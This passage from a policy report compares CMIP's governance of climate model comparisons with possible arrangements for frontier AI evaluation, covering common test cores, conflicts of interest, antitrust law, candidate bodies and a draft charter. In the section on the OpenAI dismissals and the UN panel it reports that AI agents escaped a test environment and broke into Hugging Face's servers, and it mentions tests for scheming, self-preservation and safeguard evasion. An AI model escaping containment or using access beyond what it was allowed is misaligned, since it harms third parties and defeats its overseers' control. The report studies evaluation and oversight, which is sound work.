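CMIP says the results may help users find models suited to a particular purpose, but that users should not read them as identifying "good" or "bad" models. Hoffman and colleagues suggest using the framework to choose models for a regional study, or to decide how much weight to give each model for a specific question. They expect users to look at the underlying maps and charts instead of relying on the scores.

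The Panel has also approved a rule that nobody should use the framework to draw conclusions about CMIP7 as a whole until at least three centres and three models have contributed. Until both numbers exceed 20, the dashboard is to carry a warning that the results are preliminary. At least 21 of the 27 centres that planned to contribute to the Fast Track would have to do so before the warning disappears. Authors working to the IPCC's March 2027 deadline may well have to use results that still carry it.

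A best-practice note, which O'Rourke calls "non-binding", gives more detailed advice. Members of the benchmarking team wrote it with a group on responsible data use that CMIP runs jointly with RIfS, the WCRP's project on regional climate information. According to CORDEX's *RIfS and CMIP* (2025), that group's broader task is to reduce misuse by recommending better ways to document the models' limitations. CMIP has therefore begun some of the work that nobody was responsible for in 2022.

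### Restraint and its costs

The Panel has good reasons not to rank models. No single ranking would suit both a study of monsoons and a study of sea ice. Panel members from modelling centres would also have to judge their own employers' models and those of rival centres. A centre that expected a low rank might not take part, or might withhold an unusual model, and researchers would then see less of the real uncertainty.

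The fear that centres would leave is plausible but untested. Outside groups have published scores for CMIP models for years, and the centres have kept taking part. But an official ranking could be more damaging, because a funder might treat it as a judgement of the whole institute.

The drawbacks of restraint are better documented. After the hot models appeared, each group of users had to decide how to handle them, and some apparently did not know that they needed to. The IPCC judged the models for global temperature, but its reports come years apart and its method did not cover most of what impact researchers need. The dispute moved to people who knew less about the models than their builders did.

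On balance, the Panel was right to keep the hot models but could have done more to help people use them. It could have warned, without ranking any models, that a plain average of the CMIP6 models would probably exaggerate future warming. The new framework makes such problems easier to find, but users must still decide what a high sensitivity means. ESMO's panel could help by displaying the IPCC's assessed range next to each model's value. Its authority over diagnostics and reference data seems wide enough for that, but the CMIP Panel would probably have to agree.

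## Which governance functions carry over to frontier AI evaluation

Frontier AI evaluation needs much the same work that CMIP's committees do, but the conditions are harder because the developers are commercial rivals, some tests have to stay secret, and a bad result can delay a product.

### Precedents that others have proposed

There seems to be no published proposal to run frontier AI evaluation the way WCRP runs CMIP. The closest is a comparison with the IPCC in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report. Participants saw the appeal of a body that would synthesise independently developed models of AI risk. But they noted that the IPCC's need for consensus exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer conservative risk estimates. They also noted that its reports have understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. They expected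 AI developers to exert similar pressure.

The complaint about understatement is only partly convincing, since the IPCC had good reason in 2021 to estimate future warming below the models' plain average. The worry about pressure is more serious, but it mainly concerns a body that draws conclusions, because anyone who wants a reassuring answer has less to gain from pressuring a committee that only sets experiments.

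*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes nuclear inspection as its model instead. Government AI safety institutes would agree on the best steps for testing a given risk, and each would then write them into its own country's rules. That would make the tests compulsory, whereas CMIP's experiments are voluntary.

Climate scientists have already applied their method to one kind of AI. In the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP), AI models of weather and climate receive the same observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice for 1979–2024, much as atmosphere-only models did in AMIP. *AIMIP*, a page from PCMDI, the model-comparison group at Lawrence Livermore, names the Allen Institute for AI as the project's leader and lists NVIDIA and Google Research among the developers whose models it benchmarks. A project description copied by Ecosyste.ms lists greater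 visibility and credibility for such models among the project's aims. Companies evidently have something to gain from such a comparison, but less from a test that might show their product can help someone build a weapon.

### A small core of tests

The AI counterpart of the DECK would be a few tests that every developer runs on each new model under the same conditions. Nobody sets such a common set of tests today. Developers choose most of the tests they report, while government institutes and independent evaluators run their own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests that developers would welcome some harmonisation, because they will not want to give each institute a different kind of access or repeatedly undergo tests that yield the same evidence. Climate modelling centres had much the same complaint about CMIP6.

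A common core would have to fix the test conditions as well as the questions. These conditions, the equivalent of forcings, include the wording of the prompt, the tools the model may use, the computing budget, the number of attempts, and whether the developer's safeguards are switched on. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 30%, while a tester who allows five and counts any success will report about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). A reader comparing the two figures could conclude that they came from different models.

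Most of the criteria for the DECK would suit AI. Tests that developers already run would add little work, and tests that do not depend on one year's concerns would show how models change from one generation to the next. Keeping the tests the same would be harder, because published AI test questions can end up in a model's training data. CMIP can publish its protocol for quadrupling carbon dioxide without giving away an answer. An AI panel could publish the type of task, the scoring rule and the conditions, but keep the questions secret and replace some of them each year. It would need to run the old and new questions on the same models for one round. If those models averaged 62% on the old set and 54% on the new one, users would know that a later model's 54% on the new set was not a sign of decline.

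Other tests have to stay secret because their content is dangerous. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen could itself serve as a partial guide to making one. In its 2014 application form, WCRP expected projects to release their output on the same terms as other CMIP data, and asked applicants who objected to explain why. An AI panel could also make openness the default and require a written reason for each secret test. It would also need outside reviewers with access to the secret material. Without them, nobody could check whether a developer was withholding dangerous material or just an embarrassing result.

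An AI panel would depend less on developers' consent than CMIP does on modelling centres' consent. Ai2 points out that historically only scientists with access to very large computers could run climate simulations. If a centre declines an experiment, nobody else can easily run it on that centre's model. Outsiders can test a released AI model over the internet if the developer's terms allow it. They need the developer's help mainly before release, when finding a problem can still prevent harm. A panel could therefore start with released models and use those results to argue for earlier access. New models appear so often that the core tests would have to run in days rather than months.

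CMIP's method for choosing a core set of experiments would probably work for AI evaluation if the questions were kept hidden and the test conditions were fixed. It would also bring the most immediate benefit, because it would make developers' scores comparable even if the panel did nothing else.

### The ten criteria applied to a real exercise

Specialised AI tests cover subjects such as biology, hacking, deception and resistance to human control. Anyone can publish one, and developers decide which to use. This resembles the community MIPs of CMIP7, except that AI has no common core for the tests to build on and no register to reveal duplicates. CMIP6's stricter procedure shows what an AI panel might require of such tests.

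In 2025, for example, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, carried out a joint evaluation in which each ran some of its own safety tests on models the other had already released. Both published their findings that August. OpenAI's tests covered invented facts, scheming and attempts to get round a model's safeguards, among other things. Anthropic's covered flattery of users, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have tested only released models for fear of antitrust regulators.

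| No. | CMIP6 requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Addresses a shared science question | Makes no sense yet | No common body has set the questions |
| 2 | Connects to the core experiments | Makes no sense yet | There is no core |
| 3 | Follows common data standards | Fails | Each company reported in its own way |
| 4 | Ranked, well defined, useful across models, no overlap | Partly meets | The tests ran on several models, but the companies did not merge them into one ranked list |
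| 5 | More than one group has tried each top-priority experiment | Mostly meets | Tests built at one company worked on the other's models, but their inventors ran them |
| 6 | About eight centres commit to the top tier | Fails | Two developers took part |
| 7 | Has an analysis plan | Apparently fails | Neither company seems to have published a plan beforehand |
| 8 | Applicants complete a questionnaire | Makes no sense yet | There is no panel to read it |
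| 9 | Publishes a paper on its design | Partly meets | Both companies described their tests, but no journal reviewed a full protocol |
| 10 | Considers writing up results with the modelling groups | Makes no sense for AI | Developers would help write the findings on their own models |

The companies were not applying to anyone, so these results are not a criticism of them. Three of the four requirements that now make no sense would make sense once a panel existed. The exception is shared authorship, because in AI the evaluator should write the conclusions, though the developer should be able to correct factual errors before publication.

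The prior-trial rule would work better in AI if the panel asked two teams to run each new test on the same model and published both results. The 2025 exercise showed that a test could run on another company's models, but not that a second team could follow the instructions and get the same score. Repeating an AI test usually costs far less than repeating a long climate simulation.

The threshold of eight does not fit an industry with so few large developers. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Just Security, 2026) names six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adding SpaceXAI, which is not a member, makes seven. In CMIP6, eight was about a quarter of the groups that planned to take part. A quarter of seven is just under two, so any two companies could get a test approved. A threshold matters less when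 outsiders can run the test themselves, so a panel might require developers' commitments only for tests on unreleased models.

An AI panel would also need two requirements that CMIP6's list lacks. Applicants should explain how they will protect dangerous material and give evidence that a high score indicates a real risk. For example, a model may answer written questions about virology very well and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory.

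### Members with shares in the result

Each frontier AI developer chooses its own testers and decides which outside evaluators get access before release, and no panel appoints either group. CMIP's blind first stage and fixed terms would transfer easily, but its conflict-of-interest rules would not.

CMIP relies mainly on members disclosing their interests. A climate scientist whose model does badly may lose prestige or perhaps a grant. An AI developer's employee may also own shares in the company. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if a bad test result delayed a product and the share price fell by 5%. By WCRP's definition, almost all employees of AI developers would have a conflict of interest on almost every important vote, and the co-chairs would have to keep granting exceptions.

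A sensible alternative would be to give votes only to people who neither work for a developer nor own shares in one. Developers' staff could advise on whether a test is practical, but not decide how to score it. The panel would lose some expertise, since many of the people who know the newest models best work for the companies that build them. It would also have to pay its members, because CMIP's unpaid service relies on employers who support it. Outside evaluators also have some conflicts of interest, because they often need a developer's permission to test unreleased models and so have a reason not to offend it.

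CMIP requires a candidate's manager to support the application. This rule would also cause problems in AI, because a company could keep the employees most critical of its work off the panel, even as advisers.

### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI shows how vulnerable employees can be when they deal with an outside evaluator. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

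OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason for the dismissals, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

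The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

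Neither side has said publicly what information was at issue, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. But both accounts suggest that developers and evaluators need clear rules before an investigation starts. If OpenAI is right, people whose work involved outside contact crossed a line that should have been clear to them, and if the researchers are right, the company punished contact it had asked for. A written agreement could specify who may talk to the evaluator, what they may share, and who decides doubtful cases and how quickly.

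CMIP offers little help with this because most of its model output is public and modelling centres have few secrets to protect. Its rule that candidates for the CMIP Panel must have an employer could even make matters worse, since an AI panel that copied it might lose an adviser whenever a company fired one. The AI panel should let advisers finish their terms after a dismissal and decide in advance what confidential material they can still see.

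### Disputes that cannot wait

A developer may say that an evaluator tested its AI model with the wrong settings, an evaluator may say that a developer withheld access, and outside scientists may doubt that a test measures what it is supposed to. No standing body hears these complaints, so the parties argue in private or in public, and some cases reach the courts.

CMIP's informal methods would work for disputes over test design. A panel could publish a draft, invite comments and move a contested item into a separate project. A dispute over a score is more urgent, because a developer may be waiting to release a product. The panel would need reviewers with no role in the original test who could check the records and rerun part of it within days. These reviewers should decide only whether the testers followed the published method. Otherwise, every developer with a bad score would have a reason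 to reopen the dispute over the test's design.

CMIP7's procedure for reporting data errors would transfer almost unchanged. CMIP tells modelling centres to record errors in published data through an errata service before they withdraw or replace the data. Users can also report problems, which moderators pass to the centre concerned. A similar service for AI tests could record wrong answer keys, faulty software and corrected scores. For secret questions, it could publish how many were faulty and how the scores changed without revealing the questions.

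CMIP's final safeguard is that a centre can decline to take part. When a climate centre declines, the field usually loses some data. In AI, a developer that expects an alarming result has the most reason to decline. A panel could not force a private company to open an unreleased model, but it could publish a table of which developers had agreed to which tests and which had completed them. CMIP already keeps such a table for its projects. If a developer refused, the table would show it, and outsiders could run the public tests once the model was released.

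### Tests and verdicts

AI developers often do two separate jobs, testing a model and deciding what to do about the result. A company may choose and run the test, set the level of risk it will accept, and then decide whether to release the model. CMIP keeps the two jobs apart. *How to judge a model beauty contest?*, an essay on climate modelling, compares ranking the models to college admissions, where someone first has to decide what makes a good applicant.

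An AI panel would have good reason to keep the same separation. People would object less to a common test if its designers had no say over which products could go on sale. Different users also need different verdicts, since a hospital may care most about whether a model invents facts and a government about whether it helps people make weapons.

But a panel could also help readers interpret scores. Suppose a model shows no dangerous behaviour in 100 independent trials. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true rate of dangerous behaviour could still be almost 3%, because a model with a 3% rate would pass all 100 trials about once in 21 tries. Over a million similar uses, a 3% rate would mean about 30,000 failures. The panel could print this upper limit beside the score without recommending anything. CMIP offered too little help of this kind when its hot models appeared.

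A body can safely compare models without judging them only if someone else is responsible for the verdict. A climate model that overestimates warming can stay in an archive for years while scientists argue about it. But a dangerous AI model may do harm as soon as it is released, so a developer or regulator has to reach a verdict by a certain date, using a threshold that it set before seeing the results. An AI evaluation body could therefore follow CMIP in not judging models itself, but it could not leave users to work out the consequences, as CMIP does.

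### What rivals may do together

Not letting the panel issue verdicts would also help with antitrust law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others under a "rule of reason". Felstead lists joint safety tests among the forms of cooperation that could reduce risk. He considers an agreement to pause development much harder to defend, because a court could treat it as a deal to restrict output.

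On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say the companies agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They rely largely on events of 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging industry-wide cooperation on a slowdown and leaders of the other three companies publicly responded in agreement.

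In that essay, Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the work did not need to wait for an exemption. Three days later, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that OpenAI was already working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google. The plaintiffs are challenging an alleged private agreement, not companies' requests for regulation or an exemption, and a court has yet to decide whether there was an agreement.

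Most specialists who have commented oppose a special antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects unnamed experts' opinions on coordinating the release of new capabilities. The most common view was that existing law could handle this, but that official guidance would help. One expert thought a standard-setting organisation, which would be similar to a test panel, might work within the current rules. Another warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competitors. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

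Politicians and campaigners have been harsher about the companies' motives. The subtitle of Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the bid "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). These critics were reacting to a request to be allowed to agree on limits to development, and their objections apply much less to companies that run the same test and then make their own decisions.

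Even so, legal uncertainty seems to have limited cooperation. Just Security quotes the Frontier Model Forum's director, Chris Meserole, as saying that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers. In December 2024, the US government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. New guidance would bind only the federal agencies, so private plaintiffs like the four subscribers could still sue.

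A bill introduced in July 2026 would go further by giving companies a defence in court if they could prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address certain listed risks. These include help with weapons, serious threats to infrastructure, and loss of the ability to oversee or disable an AI system. Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) says that legal uncertainty discourages developers from working together on threat assessments, testing and safeguards. Just Security's article supports the bill but discloses that its authors' organisation advised the sponsors. Joint tests for invented facts or flattery would probably fall outside the listed risks, so the bill alone would not protect a broad core of tests.

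The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, an older law, may suit a test panel better. It guarantees qualifying joint research a rule-of-reason analysis and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead notes that the Act's definition of a joint venture includes experiments and prototype testing but excludes agreements to restrict output. According to Just Security, the Act's notification process is a poor fit for fast, informal exchanges between researchers. Notification would be much easier for a panel with written rules and regular rounds of tests.

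The panel could lower the legal risk further by barring members from discussing prices or release dates, and by keeping the tests open to small developers and cheap enough for them to run. No result should automatically trigger a joint pause. Lawfare reports that Anthropic has said it would expect to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If companies tied such a pause to the panel's scores, a court might treat the whole arrangement as an agreement to restrict output. The panel could also ask the Department of Justice to review its plans before the first round. A review can take months, which is too slow in an emergency but acceptable for core tests meant to last for years.

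## Which bodies could take the role for frontier AI

An AI counterpart to the CMIP Panel would choose a small core of tests, fix the conditions for running them and publish comparable results, but leave others to judge those results. No existing organisation does all of this. The network of government AI institutes comes closest, because its members already test models together, but it has no published rules for votes or appeals. The best arrangement is probably a new scientific panel that chooses the tests and has the institutes run them.

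A study of twelve African evaluation projects suggests that a panel that chooses tests also needs laboratories it can rely on to run them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for independence. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from developers or equipment suppliers, to run and repeat their tests, and to keep doing so over time. Teams that designed a test but depended on others for computing, money or model access reached partial independence at most. The only two teams that reached a high level controlled both the design and the resources. The sample is small, and Adan and colleagues concede that the link between controlling resources and independence follows partly from their definition.

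### The network of government institutes

Nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). In July 2026 its members were still the original ten: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not a member. NIST, the US standards agency, announced in 2024 that the US would be the first chair. The UK became coordinator when the name changed, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

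The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes a forum for technical cooperation and contains no rules for voting or settling disputes. Each government appoints and pays the staff of its own institute, and developers have no vote.

The network has more practical experience than any other intergovernmental candidate. It has published three joint testing exercises: a pilot in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents that July. Some members also have good access to models. The British institute has access to models before release. METR has also tested OpenAI models before release, so *Signals in the Noise* (2026) overstates the difference when it describes the institute's access as something no other independent body has achieved. Unlike most charities, though, a government institute can handle classified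 information about weapons.

The members have not shared control of the joint tests equally. Adan and colleagues recorded each institute's work in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. In the language exercise, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own platform. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the exercise on agents, but there is no record of it running a model in any exercise. There is no record of Canada running one either, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. The documents do not show whether either country chose its limited role. In the exercise on agents, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice the errors had little control over the scoring tools.

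In July 2026 the network completed its first common guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests that software can grade, such as multiple-choice questions. It leaves out some of the main concerns in frontier AI evaluation: AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, measurements of how often a model misbehaves, and the interpretation of results. The guidance helps evaluators choose among existing tests but doesn't name a core set that everyone should run.

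It does identify a choice for a common panel, which would have to decide whether its core tests measure performance under identical conditions or at each model's best, or pay for both. Evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but they may need to adapt the prompts to each model to find out the most it can do.

The hardest objection to answer is that governments control the network. An institute can hardly publish a result that its ministers want to keep secret, and a new government can change its priorities. The network dropped "safety" from its name, and its guidance now presents evaluation largely as a way to support trusted adoption of AI. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests a clearer structure, with a secretariat and three tiers of membership, but countries with established institutes would hold full decision-making powers.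 *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes nuclear-style inspection, which would also leave governments in charge.

Government control matters less if the institutes only run the tests. An outside panel could choose the tests, ask institutes in two countries to repeat the most important ones, and publish the scores. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the work. This would spread the expertise needed to check another institute's results.

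### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the clearest appointment procedure of any candidate body. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Three UN bodies reviewed over 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General*. The first members' terms run until 11 February 2029 (IISD, *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*).

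The panel can work quickly. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (Xinhua, 2026). In September, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it published a brief on the incident. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the panel concluded that stopping this incident does not show that people can reliably control AI agents.

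But the panel's job is to assess existing research, and its reports must be "non-prescriptive". It has no right to inspect a model and no laboratory of its own. The Assembly also limited the panel's work to non-military matters, so a government could object if the panel commissioned tests of whether a model helps to build weapons.

The panel's rules on conflicts of interest are incomplete too. Candidates must disclose their interests when nominated, and members must keep that information up to date, but the resolution has no rule for when a member must stand aside. It bars UN employees from membership but not employees of AI companies. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine worried about a possible conflict involving an expert nominated by Russia. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest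 After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged close ties between the panel and donors who had financed companies it assesses. Such ties would not prove that anyone changed a finding, but the dispute suggests that disclosure alone does not secure trust.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes a general problem for such bodies, which need both political support from governments and freedom from their influence. Choosing tests would make it harder to have both, because each choice could affect a country's leading companies. Instead of choosing tests itself, the panel could use the results of common tests in its reports, as the IPCC uses results from CMIP. It could do so under its present mandate, which the Assembly may reconsider during the session that opens in September 2027.

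### The EU's panel of independent experts

The EU has a scientific panel with the narrower job of helping to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel's members met in person for the first time on 23 November 2026. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission selects the experts, who must be independent of AI providers. They can warn the Commission about serious risks from general-purpose models. The Commission can then demand access to a model and appoint outside experts, including panel members, to evaluate it.

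The EU panel has a stronger legal means of getting access to models than any other candidate. But its experts advise a regulator that can fine developers, so a company's lawyers would treat each common test as possible evidence against the company. Countries outside the EU also have no say in who is appointed to the panel. The panel would therefore be a poor choice to host a worldwide core set of tests, although the Commission could adopt such tests and use its powers when a developer refused to cooperate.

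### Industry bodies and consortia

The Frontier Model Forum's six members fund and govern it. They build many of the models that a common panel would test, and they know which tests are practical. This industry-led route has some political support in the US. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that Donald Trump brought together several leading executives in September 2026 to sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation.

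MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, has more experience with common tests. Its best-known benchmark, MLPerf, measures how fast computer systems run AI. Companies that submit results review one another's submissions and can object before publication. This procedure is the closest any candidate has to a working system for handling disputes over scores.

Both bodies have the same drawback: the companies would help set the tests for their own products. MLPerf's peer review works partly because a chip maker gains when it exposes a rival's inflated score, but AI developers might all prefer an easy safety test. The Forum's members also don't include SpaceXAI or the Chinese developers.

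Industry could instead contribute money and technical advice without having votes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among its reviewers, while the British institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provided its secretariat. Under a similar division, developers could point out impractical instructions before a test began. MLCommons could maintain the software, as long as outsiders decided what the test measured and when a score was valid.

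### Independent evaluators

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, is a non-profit that relies mainly on donations. Its staff decide how to run a test, and developers have no vote in the organisation. Evaluators like METR can hire specialists quickly and publish without a minister's approval.

The main weakness of charities that evaluate AI is that developers can refuse them access, which gives the charities a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. They also choose their own leaders, so a government or a rival developer may ask why a private charity should set tests for everyone.

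The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that deals with part of this problem. Adan and colleagues summarise its minimum conditions as follows. Evaluators need to be able to put open-ended questions to the model, have enough time and computing power, and control their methods and how they present the results. They should ideally also see the model's internal workings. AEF-1 shows whether an evaluation met these conditions, but it cannot make a developer grant access.

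A common panel could negotiate multi-year access for several evaluators at once. A developer that wanted to punish one evaluator for a bad result would then have to break its agreement with all of them. The panel would also settle who has the authority to set the tests, since evaluators would only run them. The evaluators would make good partners for the government institutes, especially where an institute might have trouble criticising a company its government wants to promote.

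### A new body and its possible hosts

A new body could write suitable rules from the start, and there is already political interest in one. In September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds. The signatories include leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed when the Dutch government published it.

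China supports a different organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In November 2026, China's planning agency said that 38 countries had joined as founding members and that China was working to bring the organisation into operation, according to IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026). It could also host a test panel. But if it and the institutes' network each set their own core tests, Chinese and American models might be given different tests, which would remove much of the benefit of comparison.

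An intergovernmental host might also let politics override the scientists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty with a technical body that can act quickly, but any member of its executive council could veto the body's decisions. A veto may suit limits on dangerous development, which states have to enforce, but it would work badly for test results because a government could block a score that embarrassed one of its own companies.

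A scientific host would avoid the veto. The International Science Council, one of the WCRP's three sponsors, has member organisations in both the US and China. It has no access to AI models and has not offered to take the role. It would also need new funding, and the WCRP's recent budget cuts show how vulnerable a scientific programme can be to losing money.

Founding an institution by treaty could take years, while developers release new models every few weeks. CMIP began without a treaty. A WCRP steering group set up the first CMIP Panel, and the project grew as more centres found it useful. A science council and a few institutes could start sooner in the same way, by signing an agreement to test released models.

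### What the Paris Call and the UN proposal would create

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and lists the signatories. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. The US and China did not sign. Of the seven large American developers, only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed.

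The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared standards and methods. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. If they do, researchers could compare results that now appear in different places and formats. The text comes closest to choosing a body for this work when it mentions NAAIMES as a network that could help make results more comparable.

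The Paris Call doesn't create a committee, a budget or a procedure for disputes, and it doesn't specify who decides whether a finding is sensitive. Developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to refuse. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complains that the Call has no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The complaint is fair, but voluntary commitments could still be enough to start a common core of tests, as they were for CMIP. The more immediate gap is that nobody is assigned to choose the tests.

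Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also asked for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

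The Secretary-General cannot create such a regime himself. If states accepted his proposal, they could give a test panel a mandate and perhaps make some tests compulsory, which the Paris Call does not do. But he has not specified which body would run the tests or who would pay.

The UN already has a venue for negotiation in its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets in New York in 2027. The co-chairs will consult governments on priorities for international cooperation, and their conclusions will feed into the same review in which the Assembly may reconsider the scientific panel. Guterres's one-year target falls in November 2027, soon after that session opens. A general framework seems possible by then, but a working test body would probably have to come from existing organisations.

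Participants at the Barbados summit also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies pay for regional pools of the specialised processors that run AI. This would help with the unequal roles in joint testing, because an institute such as Kenya's could use a pool to run tests itself. It would still need access to the models.

### The candidates compared

| Question | Institutes' network | UN panel | EU panel | Industry bodies | Independent evaluators | New body |
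|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | Each government, for its own institute | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | European Commission | Member companies in the Forum; consortium members in MLCommons | The evaluators themselves | The founders would decide |
| Who pays? | Each government | UN resources and public donations | EU | Mainly members | Mainly donors and grants | No funder yet |
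| Do developers vote? | No | No seats for companies, but no ban on their employees | No | Yes | No | The founders could exclude them |
| Do scientists decide? | Within government policy | Yes, on reports | They advise the Commission | Under rules that members set | Yes, on their own tests | Depends on the host; the draft treaty has a veto |
| What access to models? | By agreement; the UK's is strong | None of its own | Through the Commission's legal powers | Direct, to members' own models | By developers' permission | None yet |
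| How does it handle disputes? | No published procedure | No procedure for tests | EU courts can review the Commission's decisions | Peer review in MLPerf | Mostly by negotiation | It could write a procedure |
| Does it set common tests? | Three joint exercises and general guidance | No | No | MLCommons does | AEF-1 sets conditions, not tests | No |

The institutes have the most useful mix of access and testing experience, but the UN has the better method of appointment. Merging the two would be hard because the institutes answer to ten governments, while the UN panel answers to the whole General Assembly. A small, separate panel could draw on the institutes' access and experience and adopt the UN's method of appointment. The International Science Council would be a sensible body to appoint this panel, since the council neither builds AI models nor regulates them.

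### A model charter

The following charter is based on the evidence on CMIP and the six candidates. No organisation has proposed it, and its numbers are suggestions. Under it, the council appoints a panel of scientists to choose the tests, and government institutes and independent evaluators run them. The panel compares models under stated conditions and gives no opinion on whether a developer should release a model.

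| Clause | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Eleven scientists vote, with no more than two from one country or employer. At least three work in low- or middle-income countries. Developers and testers send advisers without votes. | Spreads control and keeps technical knowledge available |
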